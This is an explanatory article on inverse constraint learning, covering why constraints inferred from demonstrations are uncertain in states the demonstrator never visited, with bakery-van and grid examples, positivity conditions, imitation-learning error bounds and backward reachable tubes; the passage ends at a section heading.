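# Why constraints learned from demonstrations fail in states the demonstrator never visited

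## Demonstrations, constraints and the positivity condition

Inverse constraint learning infers an unknown rule from the behaviour of a demonstrator, a person or controller that does some job without breaking the rule. A program takes records of that behaviour and estimates the constraint, meaning the states or actions that the rule forbids. Engineers use the method when a rule is easier to follow than to write down. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the gap that drivers leave when they merge on a highway, which can shrink in slow, dense traffic and has to grow at high speed in bad weather. A machine that does the same job or a related one can then use the estimate as a safety monitor, a component that judges whether a state or a proposed action is safe.

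Suppose a driver takes bread from a bakery to a shop on twenty mornings, while a recorder in the van logs every position and turn. The driver knows that the town has closed one road on the map, Mill Lane, so none of the twenty trips uses it. A program that has the map and the log, but not the closure notice, has to decide whether a self-driving van may use the lane. The twenty trips are consistent with a closed lane, but also with an open lane that is slow or that the driver never bothered to try. Because the log doesn't show what happens when a van takes the lane, the program has to decide on some other basis, chiefly assumptions about the driver's reasons.

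Statisticians encountered the same problem in studies of medical treatments, and they call the condition that rules it out positivity, or overlap. It requires that every option being compared have some chance of appearing in the data in every situation that matters. Researchers in medicine, economics and criminal justice have long worked with data that violate this condition, and much, but not all, of what they have learned applies to demonstrations.

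### States, policies and constraints

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A state *s* describes the situation at one moment, such as the van's position and speed and the time of day. An action *a* is what the driver or the program does next. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. A reward r(s, a) is the score for each step; for the bread run it might be minus one for every minute on the road. A Markov decision process consists of the states, actions and rewards, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a horizon T, the number of steps. It is called "Markov" because it assumes that, given the current state and action, the next state does not depend on anything earlier (Ge, Cai and colleagues, 2025, *A Review of Causal Decision Making*).

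A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function c(s, a) and a budget α. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost is at most α. When α = 0, the constraint is hard, as with a closed road, and a policy may never enter a state or take an action that carries a cost. The states that carry a cost make up the unsafe set. When α is above zero, the constraint is soft, as with a cap on average fuel use, and a policy may incur some cost as long as the expected total stays within the budget.

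Ordinary constrained learning starts from the reward and the cost and looks for the best policy. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) poses the inverse problem. The learner is given the reward, the decision process without its cost function, and a set of the demonstrator's trajectories (sequences of states and actions). It has to find a cost function under which the best policy would generate those trajectories. The reward has to be given because many combinations of reward and constraint explain the same behaviour. Even with the reward fixed, Liu and colleagues call the problem ill-posed, since different constraints can account equally well for the same demonstrations.

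A large enough penalty in the reward would also keep the van out of Mill Lane, but a constraint is meant to hold even when circumstances change. In the survey's example, the shortest path earns 10, the second shortest earns 9, and the demonstrator always takes the second. A penalty of 1.5 on the shortest path reproduces this behaviour, because it lowers that path's reward to 8.5, and so does a ban. If the second path earns only 8 in a new setting, the agent with the penalty switches to the shortest path, which still earns 8.5, while the agent with the ban stays off it. Because a constraint is meant to apply in new settings, its value in unvisited states matters. It would not matter for a program that only repeated the twenty bread runs, since those never use Mill Lane.

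### Positivity and its two kinds of violation

In the simplest treatment study, each patient has characteristics X, receives a drug (A = 1) or does not (A = 0), and later shows an outcome Y. The analyst wants to know how the average outcome would differ between a world where everyone takes the drug and a world where nobody does. No patient lives in both worlds. So the analyst compares patients with the same characteristics who received different treatments, and for that comparison both treatments must occur among them. Formally:

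P(A = a | X = x) > 0 for every treatment a under comparison, wherever P(X = x) > 0.

With two treatments, this means that the propensity score, P(A = 1 | X = x), lies strictly between 0 and 1. For continuous treatments, such as a dose, *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Stochastic Positivity Issues* (2025) states that every dose of interest must have positive probability density for every combination of characteristics that occurs. A steering angle is also a continuous treatment.

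A table in *Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) shows how the positivity condition can fail. Two yes-or-no characteristics divide a sample into four groups. Three groups include both people who took the action under study and people who did not. In the fourth, all fifteen people took it, so the average outcome among those who did not is undefined. A common estimator, which weights each outcome by the inverse of the estimated probability of the treatment received (here, taking the action or not), runs into a division by zero.

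Such a cell can be empty for two reasons. In a structural violation, people of that description could not have received the other treatment, so more data from the same process would not fill the cell. For example, a patient with a penicillin allergy does not get penicillin, except by mistake. *A Diagnostic* adds the example of illegal treatments, which are similar to the closed road. In a practical violation, the probability of receiving the treatment is small but positive, and nobody of that description in the sample happened to receive it. Zhu, Mitra and Roy (2021), in *Addressing Positivity Violations in Causal Effect Estimation using Gaussian Process Priors*, imagine a study in which, by chance, no man between 35 and 45 received treatment A. A larger study would probably include some who did.

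The distinction lies in the process that produced the data, and often cannot be identified from the data alone. Zivich and colleagues imagine two populations that could have produced their table. In one, nobody in the problem group can abstain; in the other, each member abstains with probability 0.01. They describe the analyst who draws the empty cell from the second population as unlucky, but the chance that fifteen such people include no abstainer is 0.99^15, or 86 per cent. An empty cell is the usual result when the option is rare and the group is small. To decide which population is real, the analyst needs outside knowledge, such as the rules under which doctors prescribe.

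Bonvini, McClean and colleagues (2021) point out in *Incremental causal effects* that positivity is the only one of the three standard assumptions of causal inference that is testable in principle, though a conclusive test would need unlimited data. Their example is the effect of behavioural health services on re-arrest among people on probation. Some probationers must attend as a condition of probation, so their propensity score is 1, and others almost never go. Neither group allows much comparison between people who attend and people who don't.

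An analyst who believes that the gap is structural has to change the question, either by leaving out the cases without overlap (trimming) or by reporting a range of possible answers instead of one number (partial identification). If the gap is practical, more data may close it, or a statistical model may fill it by extending a trend from neighbouring groups. The model's estimate is only as good as its assumptions, which can't be checked with data from the empty cell because there are none. Zivich and colleagues fitted a random forest, a flexible learning method built from many decision trees, to their small table. When each end point of a tree had to contain at least ten people, the estimates were close to those of a plain logistic regression. When the minimum was five, the division by zero could return. Whether the empty cell got a usable estimate therefore depended on a software setting,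 not on any fact about the people in the study. Neural networks that learn constraints raise the same worry on a larger scale, because a network returns a number for every state it receives, visited or not.

### From patients to trips

In demonstrations, the state takes the place of the patient's characteristics, the action takes the place of the treatment, and the demonstrator's policy π(a | s) is the propensity score.

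On this reading, the junction at the mouth of Mill Lane is like a group of patients in which nobody received one of the treatments. The driver passed it twenty times and never turned in. If the lane had been open and the driver had a one in a hundred chance of turning in on each pass, there would still have been about an 82 per cent chance of seeing no turns in twenty passes. So a gap at a visited state may be practical, in which case a year of logs might fill it. It may also be structural, because the driver obeys the closure and will continue to do so however long the recorder runs.

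The middle of Mill Lane is a harder case because the driver was never there. Strictly, the positivity condition does not apply there, since it covers only states where P(X = x) > 0. But a van gets there by turning at the junction, which is in the log, and the probability of that turn is zero. If we treat a state as the result of earlier actions, the missing state reflects a positivity violation one step earlier, at the junction.

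Statisticians do the same in studies where patients receive treatment repeatedly. The "treatment" is then a whole sequence of decisions, and every step of every sequence of interest needs a positive probability. Bonvini and colleagues note that the number of sequences grows exponentially. With two options per decision, ten decisions give 1,024 sequences and twenty give more than a million. Twenty trips can cover at most twenty of these sequences, so data on long runs of decisions normally have gaps.

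Theorists of offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a fixed data set without trying anything out, have a measure for this. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, explains it under the name of concentrability. Take the probability that a candidate policy reaches state s and takes action a there, and divide it by the probability of the same pair in the data. The data cover the policy if this ratio stays below some finite constant for every pair:

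(probability of (s, a) under the policy) / (probability of (s, a) in the data) ≤ C.

The ratio is infinite wherever the policy goes and the data never do, so no constant can bound it. Requiring the data to cover all policies is demanding. In Go, for example, almost every combination of position and move is reachable under some policy, so the data would have to be enormous. A weaker requirement is that the data cover a single policy. A log of demonstrations covers the demonstrator's own policy by construction, but a monitor has to judge proposals from a different policy, the one it watches over.

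### Where the analogy breaks

Medical analysts hope that positivity holds everywhere, but for a learner of hard constraints it must fail somewhere, because a demonstrator who obeys the constraint gives every forbidden action a probability of zero. The learner needs a weaker condition, which Liu and colleagues state as an assumption: the demonstrator gives every permitted action a probability above zero. Under this assumption and with unlimited data, the actions never taken in a state the demonstrator visits are the forbidden ones.

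The survey derives the assumption from bounded rationality, the idea that people settle for satisfactory choices and so vary their behaviour instead of always choosing the best option. This is reasonable for a driver who knows three good routes and varies them, but much less plausible for habit or professional routine. A surgeon leaves out thousands of harmless movements, and the bread driver may have taken the same streets every morning purely out of habit. When the assumption fails, the learner treats harmless actions as prohibited because the demonstrator never took them.

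Demonstration logs also lack the outcomes that a treatment study records, such as whether a patient who took the drug recovered. They contain only states and actions, with no label for "safe" or "unsafe", and the learner assumes that whatever the demonstrator did was allowed. Every example therefore shows permitted behaviour, and a learner could account for all of them by forbidding everything else. Liu and colleagues call this a trivial solution. It would keep the van out of Mill Lane, but also out of every other street the driver did not use.

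To avoid that result, designers build in a preference. Anwar and colleagues train a neural network to classify state-action pairs as permitted or forbidden, and add a term to its objective that favours the smallest set of prohibitions able to explain the demonstrations. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes a more recent method, SafeQIL, which discourages the policy from entering unfamiliar states. A second network estimates whether a state lies within the support of the demonstrations, meaning the states the demonstrator reaches with positive probability. Where support looks low, the method caps the value that the policy can expect from going there. On four simulated navigation tasks, SafeQIL scored lower on a measure of safety violations than two methods that infer the constraint explicitly, though the paper lists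 the coverage and quality of the demonstrations among its limitations. Both preferences may be sensible, but neither comes from the log, so designers with identical recordings can reach opposite conclusions about the same unvisited street, depending on which preference they choose.

Demonstrations are more informative than treatment records in one respect, because a constraint learner uses the demonstrator's choices as evidence about the constraints. A standard treatment study uses doctors' choices only to find comparable patients, not as evidence about the drug. Anwar and colleagues illustrate the point with a cartoon of two bridges. The lower bridge is the quicker way to the goal, but a lion sits on it, and the simulator in which the program trains has no lion. A demonstrator who knows about the lion takes the upper bridge. Since the demonstrator is competent and the longer route has no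 visible benefit, the program can infer that something is wrong with the lower bridge without learning what it is.

Such a detour is stronger evidence of a constraint when it gives up more reward. The usual model of a competent but imperfect demonstrator gives each permitted trajectory τ a probability proportional to exp(β r(τ)), where r(τ) is its total reward and β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better option. The choice is random at β = 0 and approaches perfection as β grows. Suppose the reward is minus the minutes on the road, β is 0.2, and Mill Lane would save five minutes over the driver's usual route. If the lane were open, the driver would take the usual route with probability 1/(1 + e), about 0.27, and would do so on all twenty mornings with a probability of about four in a trillion. If the lane is closed, the driver is certain to take the usual route every morning,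 so the twenty trips are overwhelming evidence of a closure.

Now suppose the town has also closed Quarry Road, which would have added twenty minutes to the run. If the road were open, the driver would still avoid it on any given morning with probability 0.98 and on all twenty with probability 0.70. Its absence from the log is certain if it is closed and likely if it is open, so the log is only weak evidence of a closure. The same twenty trips are strong evidence that the first road is closed, because avoidance is informative only where the demonstrator had a reason to go.

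The calculation also depends on the stated reward. If the driver avoids Mill Lane because its potholes would ruin the bread, but the reward measures only travel time, the learner will infer that all traffic is banned from the lane. It will then apply that ban even to a van carrying gravel, which the potholes wouldn't damage.

### How a policy leaves the demonstrated states

Gaps in the log matter mainly because small mistakes can take the deployed policy off the demonstrated routes. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analyses behaviour cloning, in which a program learns to copy a demonstrator by supervised learning, with recorded states as inputs and recorded actions as the right answers. Let ε be the average probability that the copy picks a different action from the demonstrator, measured on the demonstrator's own states, and let each step of a task of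 T steps carry a penalty of at most 1. If a mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the copy's total penalty would exceed the demonstrator's by at most εT. The paper proves a bound of εT² on this excess. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, εT is 0.1 and εT² is 10, on a task whose total penalty cannot exceed 100.

The square arises because a mistake changes what comes next. One wrong turn puts the van on a street that is not in the log. The copy's error rate of one in a thousand applies only to streets in the log, and its error rate on this one may be anything. In the worst case, it gets every remaining step wrong. An average error of 0.001 over a hundred steps could come entirely from the first step, if the copy errs there with probability 0.1. If that error makes it get all hundred steps wrong, the expected number of mistakes is 10. If the errors are instead spread evenly, about half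 the trip remains after a typical mistake, so the figure is nearer 5. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote Kääriäinen's formula for a sequence-prediction problem with evenly spread errors, which gives 4.7 expected mistakes for the same numbers.

For a safety monitor, how often excursions happen matters as much as how severe they are. If errors are spread evenly, roughly one trip in ten contains at least one departure from what the demonstrator would have done. A monitor trained on the same log has no data about the states such a trip may reach afterwards, even though these are the trips on which it is most needed.

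Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, later softened this result. They showed that, for a given number of demonstrations, the gap to the demonstrator grows at most in proportion to T if the copy trains with the logarithmic loss (which penalises it more the less probability it gave the demonstrator's action), the demonstrator is deterministic, and the copy uses one policy at every time step, drawn from a class that includes the demonstrator's. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with rewards scaled for length, the copies did no worse on longer tasks. The improvement comes from a better analysis of how small the error becomes in training. The step from a given ε to a gap of εT² remains tight in the worst case. The favourable case also fits constraint learning poorly, because positivity on the permitted part requires a demonstrator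 who mixes actions at random. For random demonstrators, Foster and colleagues find that quadratic growth is in general unavoidable unless the task meets a further condition, akin to being able to recover from mistakes.

The best-known remedy, DAgger, also depends on whether the demonstrator can recover from the copy's mistakes. In this algorithm, by Ross and colleagues, the half-trained copy drives, the demonstrator marks the right action for every state the copy reaches, and the copy trains again on the enlarged data. The support grows to include the states its mistakes lead to. The extra cost is then at most uTε, where ε is now the error on the copy's own states and u is the most that one wrong action can add if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. For a missed turn, u is a few minutes. The demonstrator cannot repair a crash, so u may then be as large as T, which makes the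 bound T²ε again. The linear guarantee is therefore weakest for the irreversible harms that safety constraints exist to prevent, and collecting the data requires letting an unfinished policy drive towards them.

A policy can also leave the support without making an error. Anwar and colleagues present the transfer of learned constraints to agents with different bodies or rewards as a strength of their method, but an agent with a new reward goes to new places. Suppose the bakery wins a customer on the far side of Quarry Road. The road would have added twenty minutes to the old run, but it is now the direct route, and a competent planner will take it every morning unless the learned constraint forbids it. The only evidence for forbidding it is twenty trips on which the driver had no reason to go near the road.

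## A small grid in which several forbidden regions fit the same demonstrations

The bread driver's twenty trips were strong evidence about Mill Lane and weak evidence about Quarry Road, because only Mill Lane would have saved time. Chou, Berenson and Ozay made this kind of inference exact in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) by assuming that the demonstrator always takes the optimal permitted route. One of their examples is small enough for a computer to count every forbidden region that fits the data.

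The example is a five-by-five grid in which a U-shaped block of cells is forbidden. The demonstrator can move to any adjacent cell, including diagonally, and takes the shortest permitted route from a given start to a given goal. The learner knows everything except which cells are forbidden. Each of the 25 cells could be permitted or forbidden, so before the first demonstration there are 2^25, or 33,554,432, possible sets of forbidden cells.

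A trip shows that the cells on it are permitted. The first trip covers seven cells, which leaves 2^18 candidates, and the next three trips add six, two and two new cells. Eight cells then remain unvisited, and any combination of them could be forbidden, so 2^8 = 256 candidates are left. These eight cells are the U, which a demonstrator who obeys the rule will never enter, so further trips cannot bring the number below 256 if the learner considers only which cells were visited.

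Chou and colleagues got below 256 by also considering the routes that the demonstrator could have taken and did not.

| Number of demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates left by the safe trips alone | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Candidates left by the safe trips and the inferred unsafe paths | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

### What a cheaper path implies

Suppose the demonstrator's route has length 6, and the learner finds a route of length 5 between the same start and goal that uses only legal moves. If the shorter route were safe, the demonstrator would have taken it or an even shorter one. The shorter route obeys every rule the learner knows, so it must break the unknown one, which means at least one of its cells is forbidden.

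A program can list all such routes in the grid, but a vehicle that moves continuously has infinitely many, so Chou and colleagues draw a sample. Their sampler starts from a trajectory with a lower objective value than the demonstrator's. It then repeatedly changes the trajectory in a random direction, by a random amount that keeps it physically possible and its objective value below the demonstrator's. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025), a system that turns language instructions into robot control, still uses this idea, labeling simulated trajectories as unsafe if their objective value is lower than that of the demonstrated one. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) also learns a collision-avoidance constraint without unsafe data.

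The learner now has an integer feasibility problem to solve. Let O(z) be 1 if cell z is forbidden and 0 if it is permitted. The task is to find a value for every cell such that

sum of O(z) over the cells of each demonstration = 0,

sum of O(z) over the cells of each cheaper path ≥ 1.

Every assignment that meets both conditions is a candidate unsafe set. A program can find the cells that are forbidden in all the candidates without listing every one. It tests one unvisited cell z at a time by adding the condition O(z) = 0 and checking whether any solution remains. If none does, the cell is certainly forbidden, provided the assumptions about the demonstrator hold.

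No similar test can prove that an unvisited cell is safe. Forbidding one more unvisited cell in any solution gives another solution, because the first condition concerns only visited cells and the second requires only that each path better than the demonstrated one contain at least one forbidden cell. The set that forbids every unvisited cell therefore always satisfies both conditions. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019) acknowledge in *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* that the grid method can guarantee safety only for cells that a demonstration has visited. A monitor built this way can label any other cell only "forbidden" or "unknown".

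A path that scores better than the demonstration rules out more candidates when it crosses fewer unknown cells. If it crosses only one, that cell must be forbidden, and the number of candidates halves. If it crosses five, it rules out only the one combination in 32 in which all five are permitted. The 2018 method therefore also samples short detours, keeping most of the demonstration fixed and moving one or a few points at a time.

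The table shows that by the second trip, the learner had found out everything it would ever learn about the U from cheaper paths. The third and fourth trips each clear two new cells, which is enough to explain why the second row falls by a factor of four each time. The cheaper paths implied by those two trips eliminated no further candidates.

### Two cells that no trip can separate

The last three candidates agree on 23 cells, permitting 17 and forbidding six. They differ on two cells, p and q. One candidate forbids both, one forbids only p, and one forbids only q. The two cells can't both be permitted, because the demonstrator would then have taken a better path that crosses both.

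To prove that p is forbidden, the learner would need a lower-cost path on which p is the only cell in doubt. Chou and colleagues report that no choice of start and goal produces such a path for either cell, though both are forbidden in the true map. If p were permitted, a trip starting there would prove it, but the absence of such a trip doesn't prove that p is forbidden.

Choosing the trips well can help with other gaps. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes an algorithm that keeps a statistical estimate of the constraint and samples from it to choose the next demonstrations, so that they give information about the regions still in doubt. That could reduce the number of trips needed to narrow the candidates to the last three. It could not separate p from q as long as the demonstrator minimises path length, though a demonstrator who minimises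 something else might have a reason to cross one and not the other.

### Certainty only at the rim

The grid example is a special case of a general limit. Let A be the unsafe set, let A_l be the part of it that a learner can prove unsafe, and let Δx be the greatest distance the system can move in one time step. The signed distance sd(x, A) measures how far a state x is from the boundary of A, and is negative inside. The learnability theorem of Chou and colleagues is then

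A_l ⊆ {x in A : −Δx ≤ sd(x, A) ≤ 0}.

The learner can be certain only about the outermost shell of the unsafe set, one time step thick. A path that improves on the demonstration must contain an unsafe state, but to identify that state, the learner must already know that all the others on the path are safe, including those one step before and after it. That state is therefore at most one step from a safe one. A path that reaches deeper passes through several unsafe states, and the learner cannot tell which of them broke the rule.

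If a forbidden yard is ten metres square and a vehicle moves at most one metre per step, the shell is the outer metre of the yard. The eight-by-eight-metre square inside it, 64 per cent of the yard, can never be proved forbidden. In continuous time, even less of the yard can be proved forbidden. As the time step shrinks towards zero, so does the distance the vehicle covers in it, and the shell thins to the yard's boundary, which has no area.

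A complete shell would be enough to keep this vehicle out, because it cannot reach the middle of the yard without first landing on the outer metre. A faster vehicle with two-metre steps could jump over the shell, so it would not keep out every machine that might use the map. The shell is also only an upper limit on what the learner can prove forbidden. Cells p and q both lie within it, and the learner still cannot prove either one forbidden. Chou and colleagues found the same problem along long straight edges in a larger U-shaped example, because no shorter path near such an edge has just one state inside the obstacle.

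Dividing continuous paths into grid cells makes it possible again to prove that some of the interior is unsafe. The proof is sound if every cell lies wholly inside or outside the unsafe set, and if the recorded points of each path include at least one in every cell it crosses. When the recording skips a cell, the program can mark the wrong cell as forbidden. In a test with a simulated car that could not turn sharply, it marked a cluster of permitted cells beside the obstacle as certainly forbidden. No demonstration had covered those cells, and the paths through them that scored better than the demonstrations were forbidden only because they also cut through the real obstacle.

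### Choosing one set

A planner usually needs a single map, so choosing among the candidates requires a criterion beyond the data. In their larger experiments, Chou and colleagues prefer smooth maps. Their program looks for the consistent map with the smallest sum of squared differences between the O values of neighbouring cells. Since each O is 0 or 1, this keeps the border between permitted and forbidden cells as short as possible. An unvisited cell in the middle of a forbidden block becomes forbidden, and an unvisited patch surrounded by visited cells becomes permitted unless a cell there must be forbidden to rule out a better path than the demonstrated one.

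With this preference, the program recovered the larger U without error for a simulated point that could move in any direction. The paper says the preference is not guaranteed to work, and its success depends on the obstacle being a compact block. Suppose Mill Lane is a row of five cells with open ground on both sides, and the only path better than the demonstrated one runs along its whole length. Forbidding all five cells creates twelve borders between permitted and forbidden cells, while forbidding just one creates four. The smoothest map consistent with the demonstrations would therefore forbid one cell and permit the other four. This would still block through traffic, but a van with a delivery halfway down the lane might be allowed to enter.

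Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose by probability instead. They use the same exp(β r(τ)) model of an imperfect demonstrator as in the bread run. With N demonstrations and a constraint set C that permits all of them, the probability of the data is proportional to

1 / Z(C)^N, where Z(C) is the sum of exp(β r(τ)) over all trajectories that C permits.

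Each extra prohibition that the demonstrations don't violate removes terms from Z(C) and so makes the observed trips more probable. The most useful prohibitions remove trajectories that an unconstrained demonstrator would have been likely to choose. But no such addition lowers the score, so the best-scoring set is again the one that forbids everything not in the log.

Scobee and Sastry avoid this result by starting with no constraints and adding them one at a time. In each round, the algorithm estimates how often an unconstrained demonstrator would use each state, action or feature. Among those that appear in no demonstration, it bans the one with the highest expected use. It stops when the next ban would bring the predicted trajectories only slightly closer to the observed ones. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions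 differ, and use a threshold of 0.1 in their experiments. Liu and colleagues present the same trade-off as a penalty on the number of constraints.

On the bread run, with β = 0.2 as before, banning Mill Lane lowers the divergence by about 1.3. Banning Quarry Road as well lowers it by only another 0.018, so the algorithm stops and leaves that road open. More data would not change this, because the divergence depends on the proportion of trips that use each route, not on the number of trips. If Quarry Road were open, the chance that it would never appear in a log of a thousand mornings would be about one in 76 million. Even with such a log, the algorithm would leave the road open unless somebody lowered the threshold.

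In a simulated nine-by-nine grid with a hundred demonstrations, the algorithm found constraints that matched the true ones, except that it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right along the bottom edge, so demonstrators would rarely have made that move even if it were allowed. Lower thresholds led to more false constraints, especially with few demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the inferred constraints could fit the demonstrations closely even though many of the constraints were false.

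In a test with people, sixteen volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor, and the researchers estimated the reward from walks across the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm inferred from the detours that something was in the middle. It missed some of the obstacle's cells, because the cells it marked already made visits to the others unlikely, and it added three constraints that did not exist. Lowering the threshold to catch the missing cells could have produced more false constraints. The missing cells hardly matter for predicting where the next volunteer will walk, but they would matter for a robot sent to pick something up from the middle of the floor.

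A preference for smooth maps gives an unvisited cell the same status as the cells around it, so it can forbid a cell even if no path better than the demonstrated one crosses it. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm instead permits an unvisited cell unless the demonstrator would probably have used it if it were allowed. Of p and q, the algorithm would tend to forbid only one, since that is enough to block the better path.

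A third option is to assume that the unsafe set has a particular shape. Chou and colleagues (2019) describe it as a union of rectangular boxes. If the learner knows that there is only one box and that two points are forbidden, everything in the rectangle between them is forbidden too. The learner can also prove an unvisited state safe if no box that fits the data can contain it, which is impossible with the plain grid. These proofs hold only if the learner allows for enough boxes. The U needs three, but two were enough to explain the first two demonstrations, and the program wrongly marked some permitted ground as forbidden. The third demonstration forced it to add a box, which removed the error. No amount of data can guarantee that there are enough boxes, because part of the constraint may lie where no demonstration has come up against it.

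The choice of variables can have a similar effect. In another example from the 2018 paper, a robot must not drive on slopes steeper than a certain limit, and the learner describes each place by its slope instead of its position. One safe trip was enough to recover the limit exactly. Once the robot has driven on a given slope on one hill, the learner treats that slope as safe on every hill, including those the robot has never visited. This works only if slope is the only thing that matters, so the learned limit would be wrong on an icy hill.

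### Demonstrators who make mistakes or cannot see

All of these inferences assume that the demonstrator had a good reason for every detour, but people often take a longer route than they need to. If a demonstration is known to be at most 1 + δ times as long as the shortest safe route, the learner can still infer that any path shorter than the demonstration's length divided by 1 + δ is unsafe. When δ is large, few paths are that short, so the learner can infer little.

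Chou and colleagues set the limit at 90 per cent of the driver's cost in an experiment where people in a simulator had to steer around a box and between trees. The program treated any path below that limit as certainly unsafe. Between 90 and 100 per cent, the assumed probability that a path was unsafe fell steadily from one to zero. The learned map had the highest error of any of their experiments, as they had expected, because some labels were likely to be wrong. The 90 per cent limit is a guess about human skill. If the best safe route takes 100 seconds and a driver takes 115, the program treats every route under 103.5 seconds as certainly unsafe, including the best safe one.

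These mistakes occur in states the demonstrator did not visit. When a person guided a robot arm in virtual reality, the 2019 method at first forbade too wide a range of hand orientations, partly because the limit on human error was uncertain. It dropped most of the excess only after the fifth demonstration happened to use some of those orientations.

A weaker assumption is that small changes cannot improve the demonstrator's route, even if a different route would be shorter. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, show that a learner who assumes only this can never prove more states unsafe than one who correctly assumes the route is the best overall. In one of their examples, a learner making the stronger assumption can prove that part of a box-shaped obstacle is forbidden. Under the weaker assumption,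 a wall with no thickness would explain the same trips, so the learner cannot prove any area forbidden or safe.

Their paper also tests a learner that is unsure of the demonstrator's goal. In one version, the cost function has two unknown weights that may be positive or negative. Negative weights describe a demonstrator who wants the longest possible route and would make the same detours without an obstacle, so the learner can conclude nothing about the obstacle. In the other version, there are twenty unknown weights, all positive, and the learner recovers the obstacle exactly. Uncertainty about the goal is therefore harmful mainly when a possible goal would explain the detours by itself.

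When logs come from several people, their motives may also differ. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) groups trajectories, fits a separate reward to each group, and infers one set of constraints that all groups share. This can distinguish a road that one driver dislikes from a road that is closed to everyone, though a road that every group dislikes might still look closed.

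Even a careful demonstrator with a known goal may not know the area. In *Inferring Obstacles and Path Validity from Visibility-Constrained Demonstrations*, Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020) consider somebody who plans a route using only what is visible and replans whenever more comes into sight. Such a person may walk past an open doorway because a wall hides it. The path through the doorway is shorter and safe, but it would be classed as forbidden under the rule about shorter paths.

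For each proposed path, their method instead searches for an arrangement of obstacles that leaves the path clear and also explains every turn the demonstrator made, given what was visible at the time. If none exists, the verdict is "certainly unsafe". If the search finds one, the verdict is "possibly safe", and if the search runs out of time, the verdict is "undecided". The "certainly unsafe" verdict still relies on assumptions about the obstacles. One is that each obstacle touches a point where the demonstrator turned, which excludes a free-standing table that the demonstrator never had to walk around.

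Knuth and colleagues tested this on a simulated house in which a robot must reach someone who needs help. The robot has no map, only the route a medical team took earlier. In 50 runs with 100 proposed paths each, the method classed an average of 64.04 paths as certainly unsafe, 22.40 as undecided and 13.56 as possibly safe. Only 4.68 of those 13.56, about one in three, were actually safe. The robot can try the possibly safe paths in turn because it can back out of a blocked corridor, but it could not recover from a path that led over the edge of a staircase.

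## A learned driving constraint that marks where a crash is unavoidable

A car driving too fast towards a tree may be unable to avoid it some time before impact. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that an idealised form of inverse constraint learning recovers all the states from which the car can no longer avoid a tree. A learner that watches careful drivers would therefore identify more than the locations of the trees.

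Suppose a car is on a straight track with a tree at the end and no room to steer. Its state is its distance d from the tree and its speed v. If the brakes slow it at a constant rate b, it needs v²/(2b) metres to stop.

| Speed | Stopping distance, strong brakes (8 m/s²) | Stopping distance, weak brakes (4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 6.25 m | 12.5 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 25 m | 50 m |
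| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 56.25 m | 112.5 m |

The true constraint forbids only contact with the tree, so the unsafe set consists of the states in which the car has hit it. At 20 m/s and 30 metres from the tree, the car with strong brakes can stop with five metres to spare. The car with weak brakes is not yet in the unsafe set, but it will hit the tree at about 13 m/s even if the driver brakes immediately. Control engineers use the term backward reachable tube for the set of states from which a crash is unavoidable, together with the unsafe set itself. On this track, it contains every state with d < v²/(2b). The unsafe set is the same for both cars, but at 20 m/s the tube starts 25 metres from the tree for the car with strong brakes and 50 metres from it for the car with weak brakes.

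The general definition allows for disturbances such as wind. A state lies outside the tube if some way of controlling the vehicle keeps it out of the unsafe set forever, whatever the disturbance does. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a standard way to compute the tube, treats this as a game in which the controller maximizes the vehicle's smallest distance from the unsafe set over time and the disturbance minimizes it. The value V(s) is the resulting distance, counted as negative inside the set, and the tube is the region where V(s) is negative. For the braking car without disturbances, V = d − v²/(2b). If wet leaves can reduce the strong brakes' deceleration by up to 1 m/s², the stopping distance at 20 m/s grows from 25 to 28.6 metres, and the tube grows too.

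This computation needs a lot of computing power when there are many state variables, although engineers have run it inside a learned model of the world. It also requires somebody to specify the unsafe set first, which is unnecessary if demonstrations can supply the tube.

### Two rules that produce the same driving

Two drivers with the same car and the same goal have identical best policies if one may not touch the tree and the other may not enter the tube (Lemma 4.1 of the paper). A policy that never touches the tree can't enter the tube, because contact would follow, and a policy that never enters the tube can't touch the tree, because the tree lies inside it. Both drivers therefore choose the best policy from the same set.

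So no number of trips in that car can show which of the two rules the driver obeys. The grid example had a similar ambiguity about the two cells p and q, but here it covers every doomed state outside the unsafe set.

The lemma holds only if trips last long enough for the crash to happen. A log that ends with the car ten metres from the tree at 20 m/s contains no contact, although the car is deep inside the tube. When there are disturbances, a state belongs to the tube if the worst one would cause a crash, so a driver who gambles that the leaves are dry could cross part of the tube and survive. The proof assumes that entering the tube always leads to failure, which fits a demonstrator who guards against the worst case.

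### How a classifier arrives at the tube

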